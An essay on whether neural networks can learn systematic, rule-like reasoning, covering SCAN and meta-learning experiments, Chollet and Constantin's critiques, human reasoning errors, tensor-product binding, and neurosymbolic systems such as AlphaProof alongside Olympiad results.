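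Later designs avoid the particular failure with odd numbers. If all four positions had to use the same weight, the examples of the second digit would bring it close to 1, and the network would copy 1111 correctly. Image-recognition networks share weights in this way across a picture, and transformers, the attention-based networks behind today's language models, share them across positions in a text. A critic can fairly object that the engineer has built in the assumption that all positions should be treated alike. But this one assumption is general enough to help with many tasks, and the network still has to learn the rule for each task.

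Marcus has since applied his argument to large language models. He thinks they also lack explicit variables and will fail when they have to extrapolate beyond their training data, which can't cover every possible case. The calculation with binary digits doesn't establish this, because it depends on separate weights for separate positions. His broader claim depends on whether language models lack variables, which researchers can investigate by examining how the networks work internally.

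### Learning to "jump"

Lake and Baroni (2017), in *Generalization without Systematicity*, turned the philosophical argument into a test called SCAN. It consists of 20,910 simple commands built from 13 words, and a network has to translate each command into a sequence of actions. For example, "jump left" becomes LTURN JUMP, and "jump thrice" becomes JUMP JUMP JUMP. The rules have no exceptions. Lake and Baroni trained many versions of recurrent networks, the leading type for translation at the time, which read a sentence one word at a time. They varied which commands they kept out of the training data:

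| Commands kept for the test | Example | Best accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| A random 20 percent | "jump opposite right after walk around right thrice" | 99.8% |
| All commands that need 24 or more actions | "jump around left twice and walk opposite right thrice" | 20.8% |
| All longer commands with "turn left" | "turn left thrice" | 90.3% |
| All longer commands with "jump" | "jump twice" | 1.2% |

The first result is impressive because the networks had never seen those exact commands, though they had seen most of the parts many times in slightly different contexts. In the last two tests, the network learned one command only in isolation and had to combine it with words like "twice", which it had learned with other verbs.

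The difference between "turn left" and "jump" comes from how the network practiced the actions. "Walk left" also requires a left turn, so the network practiced that action in many combinations. It encountered the action of jumping only after the single word "jump". Lake and Baroni measured how similar one network's vectors were, on a scale where 1 means that two vectors point in the same direction. "Run" and "look" scored 0.73. The command closest to "jump" was "run", at only 0.15. *Rearranging the Familiar* (2018), which strengthened these results with further tests, also attributes the failure to the new verb's vector. The vector for "jump" did not resemble those of other verbs, so what the network had learned about "run twice" did not carry over, whereas a rule over symbols would not need the resemblance.

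With 8 longer "jump" commands in the training data, accuracy on the rest rose to 38.3 percent, then to 77.8 percent with 16 and 88.4 percent with 32. A learner who had grasped the rule for "twice" would not need 32 demonstrations for each new verb. Even the network that did well on "turn left" made odd mistakes. It carried out "jump right and turn left twice" correctly but failed on "jump right and turn left".

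Lake and Baroni found the same weakness in a small translation network. They added the invented sentence "I am daxy" to its English-French training data a thousand times, with the translation "je suis daxiste". They then tested the network on eight simple variations, such as "he is daxy" and "you are not daxy", and it translated only one correctly.

These experiments refute the idea that standard training automatically produces systematic networks, but they leave open whether other training could. The SCAN networks learned only from SCAN commands, which gave them little evidence that jumping is the same kind of thing as walking. A person taking the test already knows what a verb is. Lake and Baroni acknowledged this difference and suggested training networks in how to learn, so that they might discover rules shared by many tasks.

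### Practice on many small languages

They tried this six years later. Lake and Baroni (2023), in *Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network*, compared people and a transformer on an invented language whose sentences stand for rows of colored circles. Four of its seven words stand for colors. For example, "dax" means red, "wif" means green and "lug" means blue. The other three words are functions:

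- "Fep" repeats the color before it three times, so "dax fep" is red, red, red.
- "Blicket" puts the color on its right between two copies of the color on its left, so "wif blicket dax" is green, red, green.
- "Kiki" swaps whatever stands on either side of it, so "dax kiki lug" is blue, red.

The learner sees 14 examples but is not told the rules, and must then interpret 10 new sentences. One is "wif blicket dax kiki lug". The part before "kiki" gives green, red, green, and the part after it gives blue. "Kiki" swaps the two parts, so the answer is blue, green, red, green.

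The 25 people in the study gave exactly the right answer 80.7 percent of the time. Lake and Baroni first trained the transformer, which had about 1.4 million weights, on 100,000 episodes, each with its own randomly generated grammar. A word that meant red in one episode could be a function in the next, so the network had to infer meanings from the examples instead of remembering them. After this meta-learning, they froze the weights and tested the network on a new grammar, where it was right 82.4 percent of the time. On answers longer than any in the 14 examples, the network scored 77.8 percent and people scored 72.5 percent.

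The network matches people closely partly because Lake and Baroni deliberately mixed typical human mistakes into the training answers, at about the rate people had made them. When the best version of the network always gave its most probable answer, it got everything right on this task.

The improvement on SCAN is better evidence that the training worked. On the "jump" test, a transformer with ordinary training was wrong 99.27 percent of the time. A similar transformer trained with meta-learning was wrong 0.22 percent of the time, though it still had no built-in symbolic machinery. The 2017 failure was therefore due to how people trained networks, and a standard network can use a new verb systematically.

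The method did not help with SCAN's longer action sequences, where the error rate was 100 percent. Lake and Baroni accept that their network handles a new language only if it resembles the languages it practiced on. It also can't produce an output symbol it has never produced before. This is another form of the problem in Marcus's odd-number example. The network can go beyond the examples in a single episode, but it has trouble going beyond the kinds of episode it was trained on.

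Critics have argued that the network's achievement is even narrower. Lake and Baroni set aside 200 episodes with new grammars to check the training. In *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Legacy*, Woydt, Wüst and colleagues (2025) compared only the combinations of functions in the grammars, ignoring which word had which meaning, and found that 179 of the 200 combinations had already appeared in training. The network could therefore have memorized those combinations and only worked out which word played which part. That would still require assigning unfamiliar words to roles, a limited form of variable binding, but it would not require learning a new rule.

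Woydt and colleagues also ran the trained network ten times on each question and found episodes where it did badly. In the worst, it answered only 41 percent correctly and repeatedly treated a word meaning "twice" as if it meant "thrice". Because they chose this episode for its low score, it is weak evidence of the network's average performance. The people in the original study also worked with a different grammar. Still, the episode shows that the network's grasp of a rule could fail on a problem of the kind it had practiced.

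Goodale and Mascarenhas found that the network did poorly on rules even slightly outside its training. No function in the training grammars could produce more than eight circles, so its training might include "repeat five times" but never "repeat nine times", though to a person these are obviously the same kind of rule.

They also object that Lake and Baroni showed systematic behavior without giving the explanation that Fodor and Pylyshyn had asked for. Queloz agrees that good test scores can't settle a theoretical dispute, but he thinks recent progress has greatly weakened the original challenge. Meta-learning is still incomplete as a theory of the human mind. Children do not practice on 100,000 artificial grammars, as Lake and Baroni admit, although they do get years of practice at learning words. The explanation matters less for the narrower question of what networks can do. If training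 reliably produces systematic behavior, a network can have it even if its basic design doesn't guarantee it. So far, experiments have shown this only for tasks similar to those used in training.

### Smooth mappings and distant cases

In *The limitations of deep learning* (Keras, May 2017), François Chollet, who created the Keras deep learning library, gives a geometric reason to expect this limit. A network treats its input, such as the 4,096 numbers that make up a picture, as a point in space. Each layer moves the points in a simple way, and together the layers might bring all the pictures of men into one region. Chollet compares the process to uncrumpling a ball of paper. The movement has to be smooth because gradient descent needs slopes to follow. He concludes that a network can learn a reliable mapping only if the training examples cover the space densely.

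Suppose a network learns to square numbers from examples between 0 and 1. If its units turn negative numbers into zero, as is common, its output is made of connected straight lines, which can closely follow the curve of the squares in that range. Beyond 1, it may simply continue the last line, which rises by about 2 for every step of 1. The network's output would then be about 1.20 at 1.1, close to the correct 1.21, but about 19 at 10, where the correct answer is 100.

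Chollet called this "local generalization". He argued that people are capable of "extreme generalization" because they can build an abstract model of a situation and reason from it. To land a rocket on the moon, a network would need thousands or millions of trial launches, while engineers who know the physics can calculate the path and succeed after one or a few.

Requiring a function to be smooth rules out very little. Copying a number and squaring it are both smooth functions, and both work for numbers of any size. The network in the example went wrong because many smooth curves match x² between 0 and 1, and nothing in particular led gradient descent to the one that stays correct outside that range. Chollet's argument therefore rests mainly on the need for dense examples, and that premise depends on how we measure distance. Two problems with different wording are far apart as strings of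 words, but the first few layers of a network may move them close together. A network trained on much of the internet also has relevant examples for far more problems than the networks of 2017 did.

He was also describing a single pass from input to output. A reasoning model builds on its own written steps, so it can carry out a calculation with many more steps than the network has layers.

Chollet wrongly predicted that no amount of data would enable a deep learning model to read a description of a software product and write the code for it. Language models now do this routinely. He had grouped programming with scientific reasoning and long-term planning as tasks out of reach for deep learning. His weaker claim, that networks do worse as problems get less like their training data, fits the experiments with invented languages much better. Chollet later designed the ARC puzzles to measure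 how well a system handles unfamiliar problems.

### All men, at any resolution

The arguments so far take the concepts for granted and ask whether a network can combine them. Sarah Constantin, who used the example of a camera upgrade to separate concepts from percepts, asked in 2017 how a learning system would get the concepts in the first place. Her argument begins with the quantifier in "All men are mortal":

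1. People use general statements like this one to deduce facts about particular cases, so an AI with human-level intelligence must be able to do it too.
2. A system that learns from data would have to treat the statement as more or less probable. To do that, it needs a definite set of possible men to which the statement applies.
3. If the data are pictures, the system needs a division between men and everything else that survives the camera upgrade. That takes a concept, and nobody knows how to build one into a learning system.
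4. More generally, nobody knows how to assign probabilities to quantified statements and update them in a consistent way.
5. A neural network is a simplified probabilistic model, in which each weight has a single value instead of a range of values with different probabilities. If we can't solve the problem with the general model, we can't solve it with the simplified one.

Constantin concluded that human-level AI would require a conceptual breakthrough on the scale of inventing backpropagation, and that making existing networks larger would not be enough. She didn't think such AI was impossible.

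Step 5 is a claim about all neural networks, and it is weaker than it looks because a problem with no known general solution often has one in a special case. Constantin made this point herself, noting that one standard method of calculating probabilities is not guaranteed to work in general probabilistic models but does work in networks whose connections never form a loop. She allowed that quantified statements might also turn out to be easier for neural networks.

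Step 2 is also open to doubt, because a language model assigns probabilities to tokens and never has to assign one to the proposition that all men are mortal. It can give a high probability to each token in a written proof about Socrates, and the proof will be valid if the tokens are right. People also reason about all men without having consistent probabilities for every general statement they can understand. Step 4 describes a real problem in probability theory, but a system may not have to solve it to use a quantifier.

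The largest gap is between steps 3 and 5 and the conclusion, because training might find a concept that we don't know how to specify. Constantin saw this gap, and wrote that anyone who disagreed with her would have to believe that networks will learn to represent objects "under the hood", without any human understanding how. She was skeptical for two reasons. Image-recognition networks had succeeded partly because their designers already knew a good deal about how vision works. And bigger drug screening programs and more knowledge of molecular biology had not necessarily led to more successful drugs, which made her doubt that computing power could solve a problem whose fundamentals nobody understood.

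Both reasons are analogies, and other analogies support the opposite conclusion. Nobody managed to write rules for choosing between "cell" and "cage" when translating a Russian article, but translation networks learned to make such choices from examples. Evolution produced human brains without a theory of concepts, although it took a very long time. In 2017 it was reasonable to bet that larger networks would not discover concepts by themselves, but the argument did not show that they couldn't.

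Later progress does not refute all of Constantin's forecast. She thought AI would very likely need at least minor advances, among which she counted new types of network, such as one from 1997 that was better at remembering earlier parts of a sequence. The transformer, introduced in 2017, is arguably another advance of this kind. Her stronger claim was that people would probably have to understand how concepts work before they could train a machine to learn them. Researchers can test that claim on existing networks by presenting "man" as a photograph, a sketch and a written description and checking whether the same internal representation responds to all three.

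## The view that symbolic reasoning is a learned skill

Fodor and Pylyshyn started from the premise that human thought is systematic, and asked whether a network could match it. Many connectionists reject the premise. They think people are naturally good at recognizing patterns but rather poor at logic, and learn the symbolic reasoning used in mathematics or law through years of practice with written symbols. If they are right, a neural network that can reason only after a lot of training is much like a person in that respect.

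### Long multiplication as pattern recognition

This idea is older than Fodor and Pylyshyn's paper. In *Schemata and Sequential Thought*, Rumelhart, Smolensky and colleagues (1986) described networks whose units influence one another until their activity settles into a stable pattern that serves as the network's interpretation of its input. They supposed that this takes a few tenths of a second in a person. Settling is very different from deduction, so they had to explain how people do mathematics and logic.

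Rumelhart and his colleagues proposed that people turn a hard problem into a series of easy ones. People recognize patterns quickly, they can anticipate the results of their actions, and they can change their surroundings so that one thing represents another. Hardly anyone can see the answer to 343 × 822 at a glance, but anyone who has learned the method can write one number above the other and see that the first step is to put a 6 below the 3 and the 2. This changes the pattern on the page, and they can see the next step from the new pattern. Eventually the page contains 686, 6,860 and 274,400, and adding them column by column gives 281,946. Rumelhart and his colleagues called this "real symbol processing" and were beginning to think that it was the main kind people can do.

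People can also solve easy problems in their heads. Rumelhart and his colleagues explain that practice teaches them to anticipate how the page would look, so they can work on an imagined page. They treated logic in the same way. Given "all A are B" and "no C are B", a student can draw a circle for A inside a larger circle for B, put C outside both, and see that no A are C. Later she can just imagine the circles. To conclude that Socrates is mortal, she can draw him as a dot inside the circle of men, which lies inside the circle of mortals. She still has to understand that the circle represents all men, including those she has never met, which the drawing can't teach her.

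The group illustrated the idea with a network of 67 units that took a tic-tac-toe board as input and settled on a move. A nearly identical network predicted the opponent's reply. When connected, the two networks played an entire game without outside input. The researchers had decided what each unit would detect, such as two friendly pieces in a row, so the example showed that networks could carry out a sequence of steps, but not that they could learn to do so.

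Rumelhart and his colleagues described these ideas as "highly speculative" and acknowledged a gap in their account. Inventing a notation, unlike using one, seems to require insight into the problem. They thought that invention might be the highest human intellectual ability and might involve a kind of abstract thinking that their account left out. They also pointed out that most people get their notations from their culture.

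### The same argument forty years later

The cognitive scientist Andrew Lampinen argues in *Symbols, neural networks, and mathematical intelligence* that language models now do mathematics much as the 1986 chapter described. A reasoning model builds on its own written steps, like the student with her page. It may also run a program or use a proof checker. Lampinen compares these tools to a mathematician's equations and algebra software, and he thinks using them does not change what kind of system is reasoning.

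Lampinen argues that the intelligence lies in choosing what to write. At any point in a proof, the rules of logic permit countless next steps, most of which don't help. He quotes the mathematician Saunders Mac Lane, who wrote that formal rules can't explain which of many formulas matter. In Lampinen's view, a sense of meaning lets a reasoner tell which ones matter. He thinks it also solves the frame problem, which programs couldn't solve when they had to work out from rules alone which facts were relevant.

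He also thinks that networks benefit from not following rules strictly, because much of what people know is only partly regular. Most English verbs form the past tense with "-ed", but "keep", "sleep" and "sweep" become "kept", "slept" and "swept". A rule-based program needs one rule for the regular verbs and a list of exceptions, whereas a network can learn both kinds of verb from the same examples, including how the exceptions resemble each other.

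Jacob Browning, a philosopher, and Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning, made a similar case in *What AI Can Tell Us About Intelligence*, a reply to Marcus written when GPT-3 was still a leading model. They reduce the dispute to whether engineers must build symbol manipulation into a system or whether the system can learn it. They connect this to an old disagreement in psychology. Nativists believe that people are born with the ability to manipulate symbols, and that words and numerals derive from it. Empiricists believe that our ancestors invented symbols to coordinate their activities, and that the inner monologue derives from speaking aloud.

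The two camps interpret the same mistakes differently. When asked for a beagle in a pink harness chasing a squirrel, the image generator DALL-E sometimes drew a pink beagle or put the harness on the squirrel. People who think symbolic reasoning comes in degrees would say the program has part of the skill and may improve. As Browning and LeCun read him, Marcus thinks a system either reasons with symbols or doesn't, so for him these mistakes are evidence that DALL-E had not grasped the sentence's structure at all.

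Browning and LeCun expect improvement partly because researchers have overcome other obstacles that critics called insurmountable, such as the need for hand-labeled data. This record is a good reason to distrust confident predictions of failure. It is weaker evidence about symbols, because a shortage of labels is a different kind of problem from assigning the harness to the right animal. Browning and LeCun also don't think that larger networks alone will produce human-like intelligence.

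Learning to reason with symbols also depends on having symbols to learn from. Griffiths and colleagues point out that the networks best at combining known parts learned from data that symbolic systems had generated, and that human experience is full of such systems too. They therefore use symbols to describe the problem that a mind or machine has to solve, and networks to describe the process that solves it. On this view, someone can use logic to define what counts as a correct answer about Socrates without claiming that anything in the brain resembles a line of logic.

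### How vectors can bind a variable

A network can't learn to reason about who loves whom unless its vectors can record who fills which role. Adding the vectors for the people and the roles doesn't record this. Suppose John is (1, 2), Mary is (3, 1), the role of lover is (1, 1) and the role of loved one is (1, −1). The four vectors for "John loves Mary" add up to (6, 3). The sum for "Mary loves John" is also (6, 3), because it includes the same four vectors.

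Smolensky, in *Tensor Product Variable Binding and the Representation of Symbolic Structures*, multiplies before adding. Multiplying each number for John by each number for the lover, as in Marcus's example with 110 and 011, gives a grid with the rows 1, 1 and 2, 2. Mary as the loved one gives the rows 3, −3 and 1, −1. The sum of the two grids represents the whole sentence, and it changes when John and Mary trade places:

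| Sentence | Top row | Bottom row |
|---|---|---|
| John loves Mary | 4, −2 | 3, 1 |
| Mary loves John | 4, 2 | 3, −1 |

The network can also recover each person from the grid. To find the lover in "John loves Mary", it multiplies each row by the role vector (1, 1) and adds up the products. The top row gives 4 − 2 = 2 and the bottom row gives 3 + 1 = 4. Dividing by 2, the sum of the squares of the role's numbers, gives (1, 2), John's vector. With the role vector (1, −1), the rows give 4 + 2 = 6 and 3 − 1 = 2, and halving them gives (3, 1), Mary's vector. Mary adds nothing to the first result because the two role vectors are at right angles, meaning that 1 × 1 + 1 × (−1) = 0.

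The procedure works for any filler. If a stranger called Zed has the vector (5, −2), the network can represent "Zed loves Mary" and recover Zed by the same method. This is variable binding in the same sense as setting x to Socrates. People with similar vectors also produce similar grids, so the network can still apply what it has learned about one person to another.

The grids grow quickly, however. If every vector has 100 numbers, a simple sentence needs 10,000 numbers, and a sentence that contains another, such as "Ann thinks that John loves Mary", needs a million. Smolensky also designed the multiplication by hand, so his method refutes the claim that vectors cannot bind variables but doesn't show whether training would produce anything similar.

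Critics had an answer to this kind of result before Smolensky published it. As Woydt and colleagues recount, Fodor and Pylyshyn accepted that a network might implement a symbol system, but said its internal states would then be irrelevant to psychology. Someone can understand a chess program without knowing how the computer's transistors work. But Smolensky had already suggested in *On the proper treatment of connectionism* that a mind appears to apply rules one after another only when we describe it at a high level, and that underneath, many soft constraints act at once and the system finds the state that satisfies them best.

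These two views differ on what mistakes to expect. A symbol system running on neurons should treat every filler alike, unless something interferes. With soft constraints, what a person knows about John and Mary can affect conclusions that should depend only on the form of the sentence.

### How well people follow rules

In the Wason selection task, a person sees four cards showing A, K, 4 and 7, and must decide which to turn over to test the rule "if a card has a vowel on one side, it has an even number on the other". The correct choice is A and 7, because only a vowel paired with an odd number would break the rule. Many people choose A and 4. They do much better when the cards show drinks and ages and the rule is that anyone drinking beer must be an adult, although the logic is the same.

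*Language models show human-like content effects on reasoning tasks* (Lampinen et al., 2022) compared people and language models on this task and two easier ones. Both groups did well on simple inferences, where the content made little difference. They did worse at judging whether syllogisms were valid, and worse still on the card task. On the syllogisms and the card task, both groups were more accurate when the content agreed with what they knew about the world. The models generally beat people on the card task, and the content also affected the models more.

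People make such errors even with rules they know well. In *The difficulties of executing simple algorithms*, Gary Lupyan (2013) found that some educated adults classified 798 as odd, presumably because two of its three digits are odd. They did so even without time pressure, and even when they could state the rule for even numbers. A sizeable minority thought that 400 was more even than 798. In *Even or odd*, Barncard (2013) describes another of Lupyan's questions, about a contest open only to grandmothers in which every entrant has the same chance. People tended to think that a 68-year-old with six grandchildren was more likely to win than a 39-year-old with one.

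Lampinen and McClelland (2018), in *Different Presentations of a Mathematical Concept Can Support Learning in Complementary Ways*, tested whether adults could get from examples to general principles. In three experiments with 100, 150 and 300 people, they taught a kind of arithmetic in which numbers wrap around like the hours on a clock. With the six numbers from 0 to 5, for example, 4 + 5 is 3, because one subtracts 6 from any total that reaches 6. Participants also learned two further ideas:

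- The inverse of a number is whatever brings it back to 0, so the inverse of 1 is 5.
- A generator is a number that produces all the others when repeatedly added to itself. With six numbers, 1 is a generator, but 2 isn't, because it produces only 2, 4 and 0.

Participants learned this through calculation or by moving around a hexagon, and some in the later experiments learned both methods. Participants then did about as well with nine numbers as they had with six. They did much worse when the questions concerned any number n, such as whether the inverse of a generator is always, sometimes or never a generator (it always is). Lampinen recalls in his essay that performance on the formal questions was near chance.

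The inverse of 0 is 0, but at least three quarters of the wrong answers gave n, the total count of numbers, such as 6. Subtracting from n works for every other number, and people had apparently applied the pattern to 0 as well. About half of those who got this wrong did so again with nine numbers, although the researchers had explained the correct answer in between. When participants had to write a formula for the inverse of x, Lampinen and McClelland accepted n − x, which is also wrong for 0. Only one person gave a fully correct formula, and the researchers had to exclude that person because they had studied group theory before.

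This was a short online lesson, so it doesn't show what people can learn over several years. The good results with nine numbers also show that people could apply a procedure to new cases, which Lake and Baroni's early networks could not do with "jump". The study is therefore better evidence that stating general principles is difficult than that people lack rules. Lampinen adds that adults often agree with the systematic answer only 70 to 90 percent of the time when they learn something new, and that professional mathematicians publish faulty proofs.

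### The coffee and the stew

Errors in logic puzzles and group theory may reveal little about ordinary thought, because both are unusual activities. Studdiford and Lupyan (2026), in *Reasoning as Pattern Matching*, therefore tested 142 people and 46 language models on everyday events. Each question described a short scene and offered two ways to complete it. People chose the right one 71 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing.

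People's accuracy depended heavily on details that should not have mattered. When the coffee was on the table and Ali turned on the stove, 79 percent of people correctly said that the coffee gets colder. When stew replaced the coffee, fewer than 1 percent said that the stew gets colder. People were also somewhat better at working out compass directions after Ali turned around if the landmark was a distant city rather than a nearby object such as a painting.

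Carelessness does not explain these errors. In a second group of 70 people, Studdiford and Lupyan asked participants again about questions they had got wrong, and many made the same mistake and even defended it. The models did poorly on much the same types of question. Gemma 4 12B, a fairly small model, matched people most closely, with a correlation of 0.89 between its results and human accuracy across the types of question.

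Studdiford and Lupyan then looked inside the models for the source of the resemblance. They examined attention heads, the separate attention calculations that run side by side in each layer. Some heads affected the answer more when "north" became "south", which changes the relation that matters, and others when "painting" became "mountain", which should make no difference. Switching off the content-sensitive heads made the models' answers much less like people's, while switching off the relation-sensitive heads had less effect than switching off heads at random. The models encoded abstract relations, but these were not the main reason they answered like people.

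This is direct evidence about the models but only indirect evidence about people, because researchers can't switch off people's neurons in the same way. The stew question is also ambiguous. A listener may reasonably assume that the speaker mentioned a stove for a reason, and stew is usually heated on one. Answering "warmer" could therefore be a sensible guess about what the speaker meant rather than a failure to follow the scene.

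The resemblance to people is also weaker in the best models. Gemma 4 12B was right only 61 percent of the time, while DeepSeek-R1 reached 90 percent and GPT-5.2 87 percent. The two stronger models were less like people because they avoided common human mistakes. Studdiford and Lupyan suspect that these models have learned better patterns, but the models' more abstract representations might equally have become more important.

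### Limited memory or missing rules

The main objection to the evidence from human error is that someone can have a rule and still fail to apply it. For example, a chess player who knows how bishops move can still overlook a threat. Linguists and psychologists call the underlying ability competence and the behavior performance. People in Lupyan's experiments could state what makes a number even. Studdiford and Lupyan also accept that a person who makes a mistake about the painting can step back and recognize the mistake.

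Limited memory convincingly explains some failures, such as people's trouble with 343 × 822, and why paper helps. It is less convincing for 798, where only the last digit matters, and it can't explain the difference between coffee and stew, which take up the same amount of memory. A defender of mental rules can still reply that people have the rule, but a quicker habit based on content sometimes produces the answer first.

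That reply fits all of these experiments, so human errors can't prove that the mind lacks symbolic rules, but they make it hard to maintain that everyday reasoning normally follows rules that ignore content. A connectionist can also accept that people have explicit rules, as long as people learn these rules and apply them with effort.

It is harder for connectionists to explain where the rules came from. Lupyan told Barncard that people can build computers that follow rules perfectly, and that the origin of this ability is "a big question". Students can practice long multiplication because somebody devised it, and language models learned their notation from text people wrote. Neither the 1986 chapter nor success with existing notations explains how people invent notations.

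### Whether the account predicts anything

Another objection is that the connectionist view can explain both success and failure at reasoning, so neither may give it much support. If a language model proves a theorem, a connectionist can say that it has internalized its symbolic tools. If it fails at a simple syllogism, a connectionist can say that formal reasoning is hard for everyone.

The view would be hard to defend if people reasoned equally well about beer and vowels, or if practice with written symbols made no difference to reasoning without them. But it gives little basis for predicting how large an effect should be or where it should appear. Lampinen and McClelland, for instance, had no theory to predict whether calculation or the hexagon would help more with a given question. They found the pattern in their first experiment and used the other two to confirm it.

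In *A Metatheory of Classical and Modern Connectionism*, Guest and Martin (2025) think that the whole field has changed in this respect. They date the change to about 2010. Before then, connectionists built models mainly to find out what their theories implied, and warned that a model could fit the data well without being the true explanation. Since then, according to Guest and Martin, many have treated prediction as the goal, so that understanding a phenomenon mostly means predicting the data. Guest and Martin also worry that money from technology companies creates conflicts of interest, and that many models' code and training data are secret.

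Lampinen presents today's language models as a continuation of the 1986 program, though he concedes that its founders might disagree. If Guest and Martin are right, the continuity is weaker than he suggests. A correlation of 0.89 between a model and people is a successful prediction, but it does not explain why stew misleads people more than coffee does. Studdiford and Lupyan's experiments with attention heads go further by identifying causes, though only inside the models.

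Guest and Martin criticize networks as scientific models of the mind, and they set aside engineering uses such as unlocking a phone by recognizing a face. A network could be a poor theory of human thought and still reason well. For example, a program that proves theorems doesn't need to share the human tendency to judge 400 as more even than 798.

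## The view that networks should be joined to symbolic machinery

Advocates of neurosymbolic systems start from the practical concern that a machine must be reliable if it proves theorems or prescribes drugs, whether or not it resembles a person. They would use a neural network for what it does best, such as recognizing objects in a picture, and leave deduction to a logic engine, a planner or an ordinary program that applies a rule the same way every time.

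### The case for hybrids

Symbolic machinery is appealing because engineers can write down the rules they need. Marcus's network couldn't copy odd numbers, for example, but one line of ordinary code can copy any input. Belle and Marcus still do not want to return to hand-written logic alone. They accept that such rules are always incomplete and have exceptions, and that logic by itself can't process the pixels in a photograph.

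Belle and Marcus object that neural networks need huge amounts of data, make it hard to add expert knowledge, and can't guarantee that an answer will satisfy a rule such as a safety limit. They also point out that swapping one name for another should never affect a deduction, whereas language models may struggle with slight variations on familiar problems. They conclude that a separate logical solver is "unavoidable". This goes further than the evidence, since Lake and Baroni's meta-learning experiment showed that training can make a standard network treat new words systematically, at least on problems like those it was trained on.

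A weaker claim, that symbolic machinery saves data and makes a system more robust, has better support. Scientific American's *Could Symbolic AI Unlock Human-Like Intelligence?* describes a system by the AI researcher Jiayuan Mao. A neural network identifies the objects in a scene, such as a rubber ball and a green cube, and a symbolic program works out whether one is behind the other. According to Mao, a neural network alone needs 700,000 training examples to reach 99 percent accuracy, while the hybrid reaches the same accuracy with a tenth as many and 92 percent with 7,000.

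In *Even more good news for the future of neurosymbolic AI*, Marcus reports a Tufts University experiment in which robots worked on the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle where the player moves a stack one piece at a time and may never put a larger piece on a smaller one. A hybrid with a symbolic planner solved a three-block version 95 percent of the time, compared with 34 percent for the best purely neural model. On a four-block version that none of the models had seen, the hybrid succeeded 78 percent of the time and the neural models failed. The hybrid also used nearly a hundred times less energy.

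Both examples involve a few kinds of object, and a person can easily state the relations between them. Marcus acknowledges that the Tufts team built its system for this one puzzle, and he would prefer a general system that could work out what each problem requires. Belle and Marcus describe the neurosymbolic approach as probably necessary for progress but not sufficient.

### How AlphaProof finds a proof

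AlphaProof, which Google DeepMind built to prove mathematical theorems, joins a neural network to Lean, a computer language in which every step of a proof can be checked mechanically. In *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning*, Hubert, Mehta and colleagues (2025) give a tiny theorem as an example: for any statements P and Q, if "P and Q" is true, then "Q and P" is true. Lean displays the current assumptions and the goals that remain, and a user normally types a command, called a tactic, to change them. In AlphaProof, the network proposes the tactics instead. It might prove the theorem like this:

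1. Lean displays the whole theorem as the goal, with no assumptions.
2. The network, a transformer with 3 billion weights, takes this display as input. It suggests several tactics and estimates how many steps remain.
3. One tactic picks an arbitrary P and Q and assumes "P and Q". Lean carries it out, and the goal becomes "Q and P".
4. Another tactic treats the assumption as if it were already the goal. The two formulas have their parts in a different order, so Lean rejects this tactic.
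5. A third tactic splits the goal into two smaller ones, Q and P, and AlphaProof has to prove both.
6. Each follows from the assumption, so no goals remain. Lean then checks the finished proof again from the beginning.

P and Q are variables, like the x in the argument about Socrates, and the proof holds for anything that can be substituted for them. The network may mix them up in a suggestion, but a finished proof can't contain that mistake.

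Longer proofs bring back the combinatorial explosion that Lighthill described, so AlphaProof has to choose which unfinished attempt to continue. It calculates a score for each tactic, which in simplified form is:

promise + preference × √(tries of all tactics) ÷ (tries of this tactic + 1)

A tactic's promise is higher when fewer steps seem to remain after it, and its preference is the probability that the network assigned to it. Suppose the promise is 0.9 raised to one less than the number of remaining steps. Tactic A seems to leave 3 steps, so its promise is 0.9² = 0.81, and its preference is 0.6. Tactic B seems to leave 8 steps, so its promise is 0.9⁷ ≈ 0.48, and its preference is 0.1.

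After nine tries of A and none of B, A scores 0.81 + 0.6 × 3 ÷ 10 = 0.99 and B scores 0.48 + 0.1 × 3 = 0.78, so AlphaProof continues with A. If 25 tries of A produce no proof and the estimates stay the same, A's score falls to 0.93 and B's rises to 0.98, so AlphaProof tries B. The network's ratings therefore guide the search, but AlphaProof can still try a tactic later if the network rated it too low.

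DeepMind first trained AlphaProof's network on code and mathematical text, then on about 300,000 proof steps written by people. The network gained most of its skill from practice on problems stated in Lean. Few such problems existed, so DeepMind used a language model to translate about a million problems written in ordinary language into some 80 million Lean statements, often with several versions of the same problem. A mistranslated problem was still useful because AlphaProof could try to prove or disprove the statement as written. When it succeeded, training made it more likely to use the same tactics again.

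By the end of this training, AlphaProof could solve about 30 percent of past Olympiad problems with only 300 rounds of search. Earlier versions couldn't solve as many even with far more search. Those versions also used Lean, so the improvement came from what the network had learned. Lean supplied reliable feedback and guaranteed that finished proofs were valid.

This guarantee covers only the Lean statement. On 50 Olympiad problems, the automatic translator's first attempt was correct 60 percent of the time. Lean can't check whether the statement matches the original problem, so somebody still has to compare the two.

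### Silver with Lean, gold without it

The International Mathematical Olympiad sets six very hard problems for school students each year, worth 42 points in total. For the 2024 contest, experts translated the problems by hand. Hubert and colleagues report that the experts could not translate one combinatorics problem for the whole first day. Some problems required an answer as well as a proof, so a language model proposed 500 candidate answers for each. On one problem, AlphaProof quickly disproved 99 percent of the wrong candidates.

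AlphaProof then solved three problems, including one that only five contestants had solved. It spent two to three days on each, training on variations of that problem. A second hybrid, AlphaGeometry 2, solved the geometry problem. According to Google DeepMind's *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems* (2024), the combined score was 28 points, one short of gold.

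A year later, DeepMind entered a version of its Gemini language model that worked entirely in ordinary language. Luong and Lockhart (2025), in *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard*, report that it started from the official problem texts, finished within the students' limit of 4.5 hours per session, and scored 35 points. OpenAI announced that one of its models had also solved five of the six problems. The Decoder's *Google DeepMind's Gemini wins Mathematical Olympiad gold using only natural language* adds that OpenAI's model had no internet access, code or other external tools.

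These results show that a language model doesn't need a symbolic engine to carry out hard deductions. Belle and Marcus cite the 2024 medal as evidence for hybrids but don't discuss the 2025 results, which are at least as relevant.

The comparison is far from a controlled experiment, because the problems were different and language models had improved a great deal in the meantime. The Decoder's *AI Math Olympiad wins revive the debate over symbols, reasoning* notes that symbolic checkers may have helped to train the 2025 models, even if the models didn't use them in the contest. Without Lean, people also had to check the proofs, which is manageable for six school problems but much harder for a proof hundreds of pages long.

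### Is a tool part of the reasoner?

Many language models can now write a short program, run it and use the result. Belle and Marcus count this as neurosymbolic. They complain that companies don't always acknowledge the program's role, which leads people to believe the language model did all the reasoning. In a footnote, they concede that it is debatable whether adding a Python interpreter counts in the same way as adding a logic solver.

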